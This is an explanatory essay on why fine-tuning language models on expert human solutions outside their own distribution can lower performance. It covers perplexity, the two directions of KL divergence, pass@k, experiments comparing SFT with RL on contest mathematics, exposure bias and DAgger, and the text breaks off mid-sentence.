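# Why language models trained on excellent human text can fail when that text lies outside what they would write themselves

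## How a model is fitted to text, and when a text lies outside its distribution

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and then on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Better solutions often make a better model, but training a capable model on correct solutions by skilled people can also make it solve fewer problems than before, most clearly when the solutions are ones the model would almost never have produced itself. Explaining this requires a way to measure how probable a text is to a model, and an account of how each kind of training changes that probability.

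### The probability of a text

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through this calculation for a tiny model that conditions each word only on the one before it and takes its probabilities from questions people asked a restaurant guide. The probability of "I want English food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.00003. It is this small mainly because people rarely wrote "English" after "want", which makes that factor only 0.0011. A large language model does the same multiplication but conditions each factor on all the preceding text.

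The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. A complete answer drawn this way is called a rollout, and the model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer. Because softmax never returns exactly zero, no text is impossible for a model, so lying "outside its distribution" is a matter of degree.

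Raw probability measures that degree badly, because it shrinks with length. Take a solution of 100 tokens to which a model gives an average probability of 0.8 per token (a geometric average, so that the product comes out right). Its likelihood is 0.8 to the power of 100, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At an average of 0.3 the likelihood is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Both figures look like "never", though the larger one could easily belong to a rollout from the model itself: there are a great many ways to write 100 tokens, and each of them is rare. Perplexity removes the effect of length:

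$$\text{perplexity} = P(y \mid x)^{-1/T} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The two solutions have perplexities of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. A perplexity of 3.3 corresponds to an even choice among 3.3 tokens at every step. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, warns that perplexities are comparable only between models that tokenize text in the same way.

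Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show which tokens are improbable. A solution with 99 tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.0001 has a perplexity of about 1.22, lower than the 1.25 above, yet the model would generate that one token only once in ten thousand tries. In a mathematical solution, that token may well begin the idea on which the rest depends.

### What each kind of training changes

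In pretraining, the program feeds the model the true text up to some position, reads off the probability $p$ of the true next token, and counts $-\log p$ as the loss. It adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The text it feeds in always contains the true earlier tokens, even where the model would have chosen different ones, a practice called teacher forcing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different data. The texts are prompts with chosen answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The adjustments to the network are usually smaller too. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

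This loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Its slope with respect to the score of the true token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, so a token at 0.8 gets an upward push of 0.2 and a token at 0.3 gets a push of 0.7. The further a text is from what the model would have written anyway, the more SFT on that text changes the model.

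Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, called rollouts. The program samples a group of rollouts for one problem, and a checker scores each 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The program then subtracts the group's average from each score, raises the probability of rollouts above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct one counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so the problem produces no update. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) takes this limit as its starting point.

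These methods differ in where the text comes from. Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it in its current or nearly current state, and off-policy otherwise. The methods also differ in how much feedback they give on each text, which *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats as a separate choice. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answer and a teacher model scores every token.

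| Method | Source of the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | off-policy | every token |
| RL | on-policy | one score per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | on-policy | every token |

The term "on-policy" is used more strictly in some work than in other work. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses it strictly, so even text from an earlier state of the same student is off-policy. Lambert notes a looser usage in work on human preferences, where the term also covers text from the checkpoint at which training began.

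Neither sense depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A solution by another language model is off-policy, and so is one that the same model wrote with an answer key in its prompt, if training then pairs that solution with the problem alone. The difference can matter even between closely related models. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on internal company documents, it mixed in general chat answers to preserve the model's skills as an assistant. Answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. A person's routine textbook solution, however, may be quite close to what a model would write.

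### Two ways to miss a target

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it has two directions. Write $\pi_\star$ for the target and $\pi_\theta$ for the model:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star \| \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\star}[\log \pi_\star(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_\star) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_\star(y)]$$

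Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the target often produces answers to which the model assigns little probability. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it is large when the model often produces answers the target would not.

SFT minimises forward KL. The $\log \pi_\star$ term in the forward KL formula depends only on the data, so changing the model doesn't affect it. The other term is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the training answers, which is the SFT loss.

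The direction of the divergence matters mainly when a model cannot match its target perfectly. If it could, both divergences would reach zero at the same point. Suppose a problem has three possible answers: a correct one by algebra, a correct one by geometry, and a wrong guess. Suppose also that the model can produce only two distributions over them, one even and one peaked.

| | Algebra (correct) | Geometry (correct) | Guess (wrong) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
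|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Even setting | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked setting | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL favours the even setting, because the peaked one gives almost no probability to geometry, which the target uses half the time. Reverse KL favours the peaked setting, because the even one puts a third of its probability on guessing, which is very rare in the target. The even setting gives the correct answer 67% of the time and the peaked one 95%. So minimising the SFT loss on an excellent target can lead to the setting with worse answers, though that setting retains both methods. Song and Zheng show the same contrast with a target that has two humps and a student that can form only one. The forward fit spreads over both humps and the gap between them, while the reverse fit settles on one hump.

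The link between RL and reverse KL is less direct. A common form of RL maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before RL. Lambert shows that this is the same as minimising reverse KL to a particular target:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target only reweights what the reference model already does. With $\beta$ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it multiplies the weight of each correct answer by about 7.4. If the reference model was right 10% of the time, the target is right 45% of the time, but if the reference model was right once in a million tries, the target is right only about seven times in a million.

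That equivalence needs the penalty, which many current runs leave out, as Qu and colleagues do by default. Without it, RL stays tied to the model's existing habits only because it can reward only answers the model has sampled. On-policy distillation has a more direct connection to reverse KL, since Thinking Machines use the reverse KL between student and teacher at each token as the training signal. But Song and Zheng point out that the student can write the text while training applies forward KL at each step. Who writes the text and which KL is used are therefore separate questions, although discussions of forgetting in particular often conflate them.

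### Three ways a text can be beyond a model

Perplexity measures how improbable a solution is under the model. That probability depends on the solution's wording as much as on its content. A model might solve a problem in its own words every time and still give a low probability to a terse proof of the same result in unfamiliar notation.

A different situation arises when the model's own attempts never reach a correct answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 63%. In practice researchers draw a larger number $n$ of rollouts, count the correct ones $c$, and use the unbiased estimate that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) sets out:

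$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Two correct rollouts out of 128 give a pass@32 of about 44%. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard for a model when pass@k stays near zero at a sufficiently large $k$, and such problems are common. On DAPO-MATH-17K, a collection of mathematics problems used for RL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half within 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Some of those failures come from the length limit, because a truncated rollout counts as wrong. Qu and colleagues therefore allowed up to 32,000 tokens per rollout and used $k$ as high as 128 when sorting problems for their own experiments.

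Researchers disagree about how much a near-zero pass@k proves. *The Flexibility Trap* treats the measure as an upper bound on what RL can reach, on the grounds that RL can reinforce only what it samples. But a model that is right once in a thousand tries on average has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so zero successes may just mean that the sample was too small. The model also changes during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL, including some held-out problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that the measure can also overstate ability, because a large enough $k$ rewards lucky guessing when answers are plain numbers. It seems safest to treat pass@k as a measurement of a model at one point in training with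 one sampling budget. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes roughly this approach, using the base model's samples to sort problems into solved-easy, reachable, boundary and out-of-reach.

Finally, a text may depend on something the model lacks, such as a fact, a definition or a technique. No pretrained model had seen Thinking Machines' company documents, for example, so a model of any size could only guess at their contents. In such cases, the direction of KL can affect how much the model learns. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to match a teacher on recent news it did not know, and the model reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task where it already scored 34%, the gap was smaller, with 66% for forward KL and 56% for reverse. These results come from one small model and two tasks, but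 they fit the formulas. Reverse KL gives little weight to answers the model hardly ever produces, so it provides little training signal when the right answer is among them.

The three conditions overlap but are not the same. A model may have every fact and technique it needs and still never combine them in 128 attempts. Qu and colleagues also found that a model given the opening of an expert solution could often continue it to a correct answer, though it could not have written that opening itself.

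### Failing to fit, and failing when writing alone

A model may do badly after SFT for either of two reasons. It may never have learned to predict expert solutions, even when given a correct beginning. Or it may predict them well from a correct beginning but make mistakes when it has to continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that debates about language models regularly confuse these two failures.

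The more familiar problem is that a model goes astray when it writes on its own. If it errs on 1% of tokens, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is above 86%. This calculation assumes a single acceptable answer and no recovery, so it is too pessimistic for mathematics, where many solutions are correct and a writer can notice a mistake and go back. Still, as Song and Zheng put it, a loss can fit the supplied histories well and leave the student "poorly supervised at the histories it actually visits". A procedure that checks the model's work and backtracks might rescue such a model, because it has learned how to continue.

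No such procedure helps a model that never learned to predict the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task to show how a model can fail to learn this. The model receives a list of the connections in a graph, where several paths lead out from a central start point and exactly one reaches the goal. It must write out that path. Under teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct path so far, so from the second step on it can find each next point by looking up the one connection that leads onward, without planning. Only the first step requires looking ahead to the goal, and the shortcut removes most of the training signal that would have taught the model to do so. Both a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba, an alternative, failed on new graphs of the same kind, even though the task is easy to solve by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

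The loss on expert solutions outside the training set distinguishes the two failures. A high loss means the model has not learned to predict such solutions, while a low loss with poor rollouts suggests that it has trouble continuing from text it wrote itself. The loss has to be examined token by token. In the graph task, nearly every token on the path is easy to predict, so the average loss can be low even though the model guesses at the one step that decides the answer.

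## What happens when capable models are trained on expert solutions

The evidence that SFT on expert solutions can harm a capable model is fairly narrow. It comes mostly from competition mathematics and from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The clearest cases of harm involve models that their developers had already trained to reason at length, so they already had an ability that SFT could weaken.

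### A model that gets worse at contest mathematics

Qu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gathered 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and paired every problem with a worked solution that the model had not written. They trained the model on these problems by several methods, then tested it on the same problems and on two 2025 contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

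| Training (pass@1 / pass@16, in %) | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| SFT on full expert solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| SFT on expert opening plus the model's own ending | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |
| RL alone | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |

The untrained model scores slightly above zero, presumably because 128 failures don't rule out a later success. SFT on the full solutions raised that score only to 2.0%, even after three passes through the solutions to these same problems. The model's AIME score fell by 14 points, or about four of the contest's 30 problems on a typical attempt. Pass@16 also fell by 13 points, so the model had become unable to solve some problems that it used to solve within 16 tries, not just less consistent. RL alone, which never showed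 the model a solution, did far better on the training problems and slightly raised the AIME score.

It is unclear whether the SFT rows include RL afterwards. Qu and colleagues introduce both SFT baselines as SFT followed by standard RL, but later describe RL on top of SFT as a further test. If the rows show SFT alone, the gap between 2.0% and 13.6% is partly due to the amount of training, since RL ran for 1,000 steps while SFT made only six updates (three passes through 256 solutions in batches of 128). If the rows do include RL, SFT prevented most of the gain that RL would otherwise have produced. On either reading, the model's AIME score ends well below where it started.

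One natural response is to train on as little of the expert's text as possible. For the row with expert openings, Qu and colleagues showed the model the start of an expert solution, sampled continuations until one reached the correct answer, and ran SFT on the opening and continuation together. This did less damage. HMMT scores and pass@16 on AIME stayed roughly level, but pass@1 on AIME still fell by ten points. They describe the result as close to the untrained model's, but on AIME that is true only of pass@16.

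The quality of the expert solutions is a weak point in the experiment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model wrote some of them. The one human solution that Qu and colleagues print in full, from a collection called Omni-MATH, concerns the smallest set of numbers with a certain property. The writer claims that a suitable set of $k+4$ numbers exists but doesn't produce one, and claims that smaller sets fail but doesn't prove it. Training on text like this could do harm for reasons unrelated to how improbable the text is, so the result is better evidence about the solutions found in mathematical datasets than about excellent ones.

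In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the same model. Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar worked on both this experiment and the one by Qu and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. *InT* does make the order of training clear, with SFT on the reference solutions followed by 400 steps of RL. The training problems were again ones the model had failed in every one of 64 or 128 attempts.

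| Score in % | Untrained | RL alone | SFT on reference solutions, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 5.5 | 13.5 | 19.1 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.6 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| AMO-Bench (pass@8) | 26.2 | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| Apex Shortlist (pass@8) | 20.8 | 22.7 | 20.5 |

The model that had seen the solutions beat the RL-only model on the training problems, but it did worse than the untrained model on the other four tests. Three of those losses were about a point or less, which means that SFT cancelled the benefit of RL there without doing much further harm. On HMMT, where the model had been strongest, the loss was 14 points. Across these four tests, the untrained model averaged 25.1, the model trained with SFT and RL averaged 21.2, and the model trained with RL alone averaged 32.0. Yang and colleagues report a much smaller drop, from 21.17 for the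 untrained model to 20.76 after SFT and RL, because their averages include the training problems as a fifth test.

AIME 2025 took place before Qwen3-4B-Instruct was released, so the model may have seen some of the problems in pretraining, and its score may have fallen only because SFT erased its memory of them. The November HMMT problems appeared after the release, so the fall in score there must have a more general cause than forgotten answers. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* also reports that plain imitation of expert human solutions fails.

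### Stopping early and training for longer

Qu and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how long to run SFT on such solutions. After many epochs, the model has memorised the solutions and its rollouts vary little. If training stops early to prevent this, the model doesn't write reliably in either its own style or the expert's.

The usual measure of this variation is entropy, which is higher the more widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

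$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Fitting an improbable text should make entropy rise first and fall later. Suppose the model initially assigns 95% probability to the token it would normally write, 1% to the expert's token and 4% to a third. The entropy is 0.22 nats. Partway through SFT, the probabilities might be 50%, 46% and 4%, and the entropy 0.83. Once the expert's token has reached 95% and the model's original token has dropped to 1%, the entropy is back to 0.22.

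A model with very high or very low entropy is a poor starting point for RL. With high entropy, its rollouts are fairly random, and few end in a correct answer. With low entropy, its rollouts are nearly identical, so when one is wrong the others usually are too, and RL has nothing to learn from.

Yang and colleagues found that SFT on texts to which the untrained model assigned very low probability clearly raised its entropy. Their own method, which trains on the model's attempts with one short correction added, left entropy roughly unchanged. They argue that longer SFT on the improbable texts would solve this problem but make the model lose its existing ways of reasoning.

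Qu and colleagues measured a fall in entropy, but after SFT on different text, which combined expert openings with the model's own endings. When they began RL from this fine-tuned model, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and RL solved fewer of the hard problems than it did with their own method, which shows the model the expert openings during RL without training on them. The two measurements are compatible. Much of the SFT text was the model's own writing, to which it already assigned high probability, so SFT may have made its output less varied without first having to change how it wrote.

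Neither experiment shows that every length of training fails. The SFT runs in Qu and colleagues' comparison all used three epochs. Testing the dilemma properly would take a series of runs from very short to very long, perhaps with different learning rates, with entropy and test scores recorded along the way.

Skipping SFT and using the expert solutions directly in RL did not work either. Qu and colleagues tried this with LUFFY, an existing method that places an outside solution among the model's own rollouts as though the model had sampled it. They could not get training to run stably on their hard problems with human solutions, so they report no score.

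### Examples that stay unlearned

Longer training does not guarantee that a model learns everything in the training set. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen, LLaMA 2 and OLMo 2 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, until the loss settled. They then tested the models on the same examples by turning each training answer into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer among plausible wrong ones. They counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the right option in fewer than a fifth of repeated runs. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples stayed unlearned.

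Xue and colleagues trace these failures to five causes:

- the model lacks knowledge that the example presupposes;
- the example contradicts something the model already holds with confidence;
- examples in the training set contradict one another;
- later examples overwrite earlier ones;
- rare or complicated patterns get too little training.

They tested each cause by trying to remove it. When the model lacked knowledge, extra epochs barely helped. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the model had closed 65.3% of these gaps after 2 epochs and 66.8% after 10. Pretraining it further on documents about the missing facts, and then repeating SFT, raised the share to 82.1%. Results were similar on legal, technical and financial questions, where more epochs added 1.3 to 1.6 points and further pretraining added 15 to 18. Remedies for the other causes helped less, though they were tested on different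 datasets. For Qwen-7B, keeping contradictory examples in separate batches added 2.8 points of accuracy, and adapting the number of epochs to each dataset added 1.9.

Xue and colleagues distinguish this failure to learn from a loss of ability. The tasks are also mostly factual, and a multiple-choice test requires only recognition, which is easier than writing a page of mathematics. If anything, the unlearned share should be larger for long expert solutions. The finding does make one half of the dilemma worse. If an expert's solution rests on a theorem the model hasn't learned, repeating the solution may teach the model the wording but not how to use the theorem.

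### Human answers and machine answers in 2024

Before most open models could reason at length, researchers had noticed that models learn less from human solutions than from model-written ones. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from each of several datasets, using either the human answers that came with the questions or answers that GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The datasets included GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and the algebra part of MATH, which is harder.

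| Mistral-7B trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH algebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, human answers | 43.4 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 answers | 59.7 | 24.6 |
| MATH algebra, human answers | 26.4 | 20.6 |
| MATH algebra, GPT-4 answers | 55.3 | 30.2 |

Training on human solutions helped a little on the type of problem they came from but hurt performance on the other type. Mistral-7B's arithmetic score fell about 15 points after training on human algebra solutions, but rose 14 after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. The later results with Qwen3-4B-Instruct were similar, in that the model improved on the training problems but did worse on other tests.

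The pattern was much weaker for Llama-2-13B. It scored 42.8% on GSM8K when trained on GPT-4's answers and 36.4% when trained on human answers, but the gap was smaller on algebra, at 15.0% and 12.6%. After algebra training, its GSM8K score was higher with human answers (36.0%) than with answers from GPT-4 (35.0%) or Claude (31.7%).

Ren and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's answers make better training data than the human ones because they are longer and spell out more steps. They had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step. The expanded algebra solutions averaged 484 tokens, against 329 for GPT-4's own, yet Mistral-7B reached only 22.3% after training on them. The researchers propose instead that a model learns better from text that is already familiar to it, meaning text with low perplexity. To test this, they had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity.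 Mistral-7B scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar wording and 23.1% after training on the less familiar wording. On GSM8K, the scores were 60.0% and 54.7%.

Unfamiliar wording therefore hurt performance even when the content stayed the same. But on GSM8K, training on the less familiar paraphrases still led to scores 11 points higher than training on the human answers, so wording may not fully explain why the human answers did worse.

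Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to correct Mistral-7B's own answers with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's and probably less polished. Training on them worked about as well, with the model scoring 31.4% on algebra and 56.2% on GSM8K. For this model at least, the source of the corrections mattered less than keeping most of the model's own text.

### Human reasoning written out at length

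The human answers in GSM8K and MATH are finished solutions, without the many false starts and checks that newer models produce. Perhaps training on human text would work if people wrote down how they actually think.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, first presented as *Is Human-Written Data Enough?*. They recruited former mathematics competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems ranging from roughly AIME level to US national olympiad level. The volunteers were told not to imitate the style of reasoning models, and they wrote out their reasoning in great detail, averaging about 2,700 tokens per problem.

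The group then revised the solutions three times. The second version added labelled phases, including one for noticing a mistake and one for trying another approach. The third added simple special cases near the start, as a teacher might. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people tend to write up a solution after finding it and to state conclusions before reasons.

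Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 contest problems. For comparison, they trained it on 50 solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. They roughly matched the lengths.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasoning, version 1 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human reasoning, version 2 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
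| Human reasoning, version 3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human reasoning, version 4 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview reasoning | 19.3 | 33.6 |

None of the revisions helped, but having another model edit the fourth version raised pass@1 somewhat, to as much as 10.0%. Du and colleagues suspect that the mixture of authors is part of the problem, since 50 examples in many styles may be too few for a model to find a consistent pattern. The improvement from editing fits this explanation, because editing made the solutions more uniform, but the researchers did not try 50 solutions by one person.

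Some simpler explanations don't account for the gap. The quality of the final answers doesn't explain it, because 50 QwQ solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, at 21.2%. Stock phrases such as "but wait" don't explain it either, because the QwQ solutions still gave 18.7% after the ten most frequent phrases were removed. The small number of examples doesn't fully explain it, since 50 QwQ solutions were enough, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which as few as ten examples were enough. Repetition can't be the only cause, because each run made 50 passes through its 50 solutions, which might encourage memorisation, and the model trained on QwQ's text still did well.

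Training on solutions written by a model did not always work. Du and colleagues also trained on thousands of solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model not trained to reason at length, which they had prompted to explore and to doubt itself. Pass@1 was about 12%, roughly the score of a larger model that also had not been trained to reason at length. Training on QwQ's solutions also failed to bring similar gains to the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

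An important difference from the experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct is that Qwen2.5-32B is a base model, pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Du and colleagues do not report its score without any examples. The nearest figure is 5.4%, which it scored with 20 of QwQ's solutions in its prompt and no further training. After SFT on human reasoning, it scored about the same, between 3.9% and 5.5%. Training on human text did not give the model the ability it gained from QwQ's text, but there is no sign that it made the model worse.

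## First view: the model is never trained on its own mistakes

A model that continues an expert's text well may still fail when it continues its own. Expert solutions rarely contain the mistakes the model tends to make, so during SFT it gets little practice continuing after them. Once it makes an early mistake, it has to continue from text unlike the expert solutions it was trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

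Robotics researchers knew about this problem long before it became a concern for language models. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a learner to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation. SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. A car trained this way may drift towards the edge of the road, and recordings of a good driver contain few examples of how to steer back.

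### How one error can cost many steps

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classic bound, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. A learner takes $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert at a step, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^\star$ the expert's, then

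$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a departure at step $t$, so that these probabilities add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until its first departure, the learner is in the same situations the expert would be in, so the chance that it first departs at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, its error rate on the expert's situations no longer limits its mistakes. In the worst case it incurs the full cost at every step from $t$ onward, for a total of $T-t+1$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of $\varepsilon_t(T-t+1)$ over all steps. This sum is largest when all the error falls on the first step, where it equals $T^2\varepsilon$. If the error is spread evenly, the sum is about half as large, but it still grows with the square of $T$.

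Suppose the learner makes an error at one step in a thousand, and an error ruins that step and all later ones. The chance that step $t$ is not ruined is $0.999^t$, shown in the third column below.

| Steps | Expected loss if an error ruins one step | Expected loss if it ruins all later steps too | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 9,000 | 10,000 (capped at $T$) |

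Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens almost quadruples the loss. The length in the last row is closer to that of a modern reasoning model's answer. The worst case seems to describe such models poorly, because they often write correct solutions of that length. Either they make fatal errors much less often than once per thousand tokens, or they recover from most of their errors.

Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for learners that can get back on course. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

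$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + uT\varepsilon$$

In the proof, the learner takes the first few steps and the expert takes the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the chance of a departure at that step. Going from the expert doing everything to the learner doing everything takes $T$ such moves, so the total added is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can repair any wrong step quickly, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to length. If some wrong steps are beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic. In mathematics, an arithmetic slip that the next check would catch has a small $u$, while a false lemma that nobody goes back to test can ruin the whole solution.

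The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for a different error rate in each of the two bounds. A model's loss on unseen expert solutions is evidence only about the first error rate, but the better bound depends on the second.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to reduce the learner's error rate in its own situations:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate the recordings.
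2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, because a poor first policy gets into situations that a better one would never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies the better bound, up to a constant. The $\varepsilon$ in this guarantee is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve over all the situations collected, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner can imitate the expert in all of them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing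 Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

Step 3 takes the most labor. For mathematics, a person would have to read thousands of flawed partial solutions and say how each should continue. A strong language model can do this with less human work, and *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in this way. The task was to explain how an unlikely outcome could have followed from an everyday situation. GPT-2-XL, a small and by then old model, began each explanation and GPT-4 finished it. GPT-2-XL was then trained on the combined text, and it wrote a longer beginning in each round. Human judges compared its explanations with GPT-4's own on 100 test items per dataset. On one dataset, GPT-2-XL had 17 wins and 67 losses after this training, compared with 6 wins and 72 losses after ordinary SFT. On another, it had 13 wins rather than 7, and nearly the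 same number of losses. These gains are small and come from small samples, but they are mostly in the direction the theory predicts.

### Exposure bias, and evidence that models recover

In text generation, this concern is called exposure bias, because teacher forcing exposes a model only to real text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016). Most of the many alternatives to teacher forcing that followed used RL or generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. Later comparisons found that models trained with these alternatives often produced text no better than that of models trained with teacher forcing, and sometimes worse.

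Tianxing He and colleagues therefore measured how much harm exposure bias does. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue from either a real beginning or one it had written itself. If errors accumulate, real beginnings should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the beginning. The researchers scored both kinds of continuation with BLEU, which is based on overlapping word sequences. The ratio of the two scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for beginnings of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a real beginning, the model continued with fairly good text, an ability they call self-recovery.

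The result shows that errors need not accumulate in a model trained by teacher forcing. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, because an encyclopedia article can continue acceptably in many ways. In one sample about an air force officer, the model, continuing from its own text, wrote that he became chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. The passage is fluent but apparently invented, and the invention may barely lower a score based on word overlap. In a mathematical solution, an invented fact on the second line usually makes the answer wrong.

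### Why length need not matter

There is also a theoretical objection to the quadratic bound. It takes a per-step error rate as given and then assumes the worst about everything after an error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how good a policy becomes after training on $n$ complete expert demonstrations with the log loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Suppose the expert is deterministic and is one of the policies that the learner could represent. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

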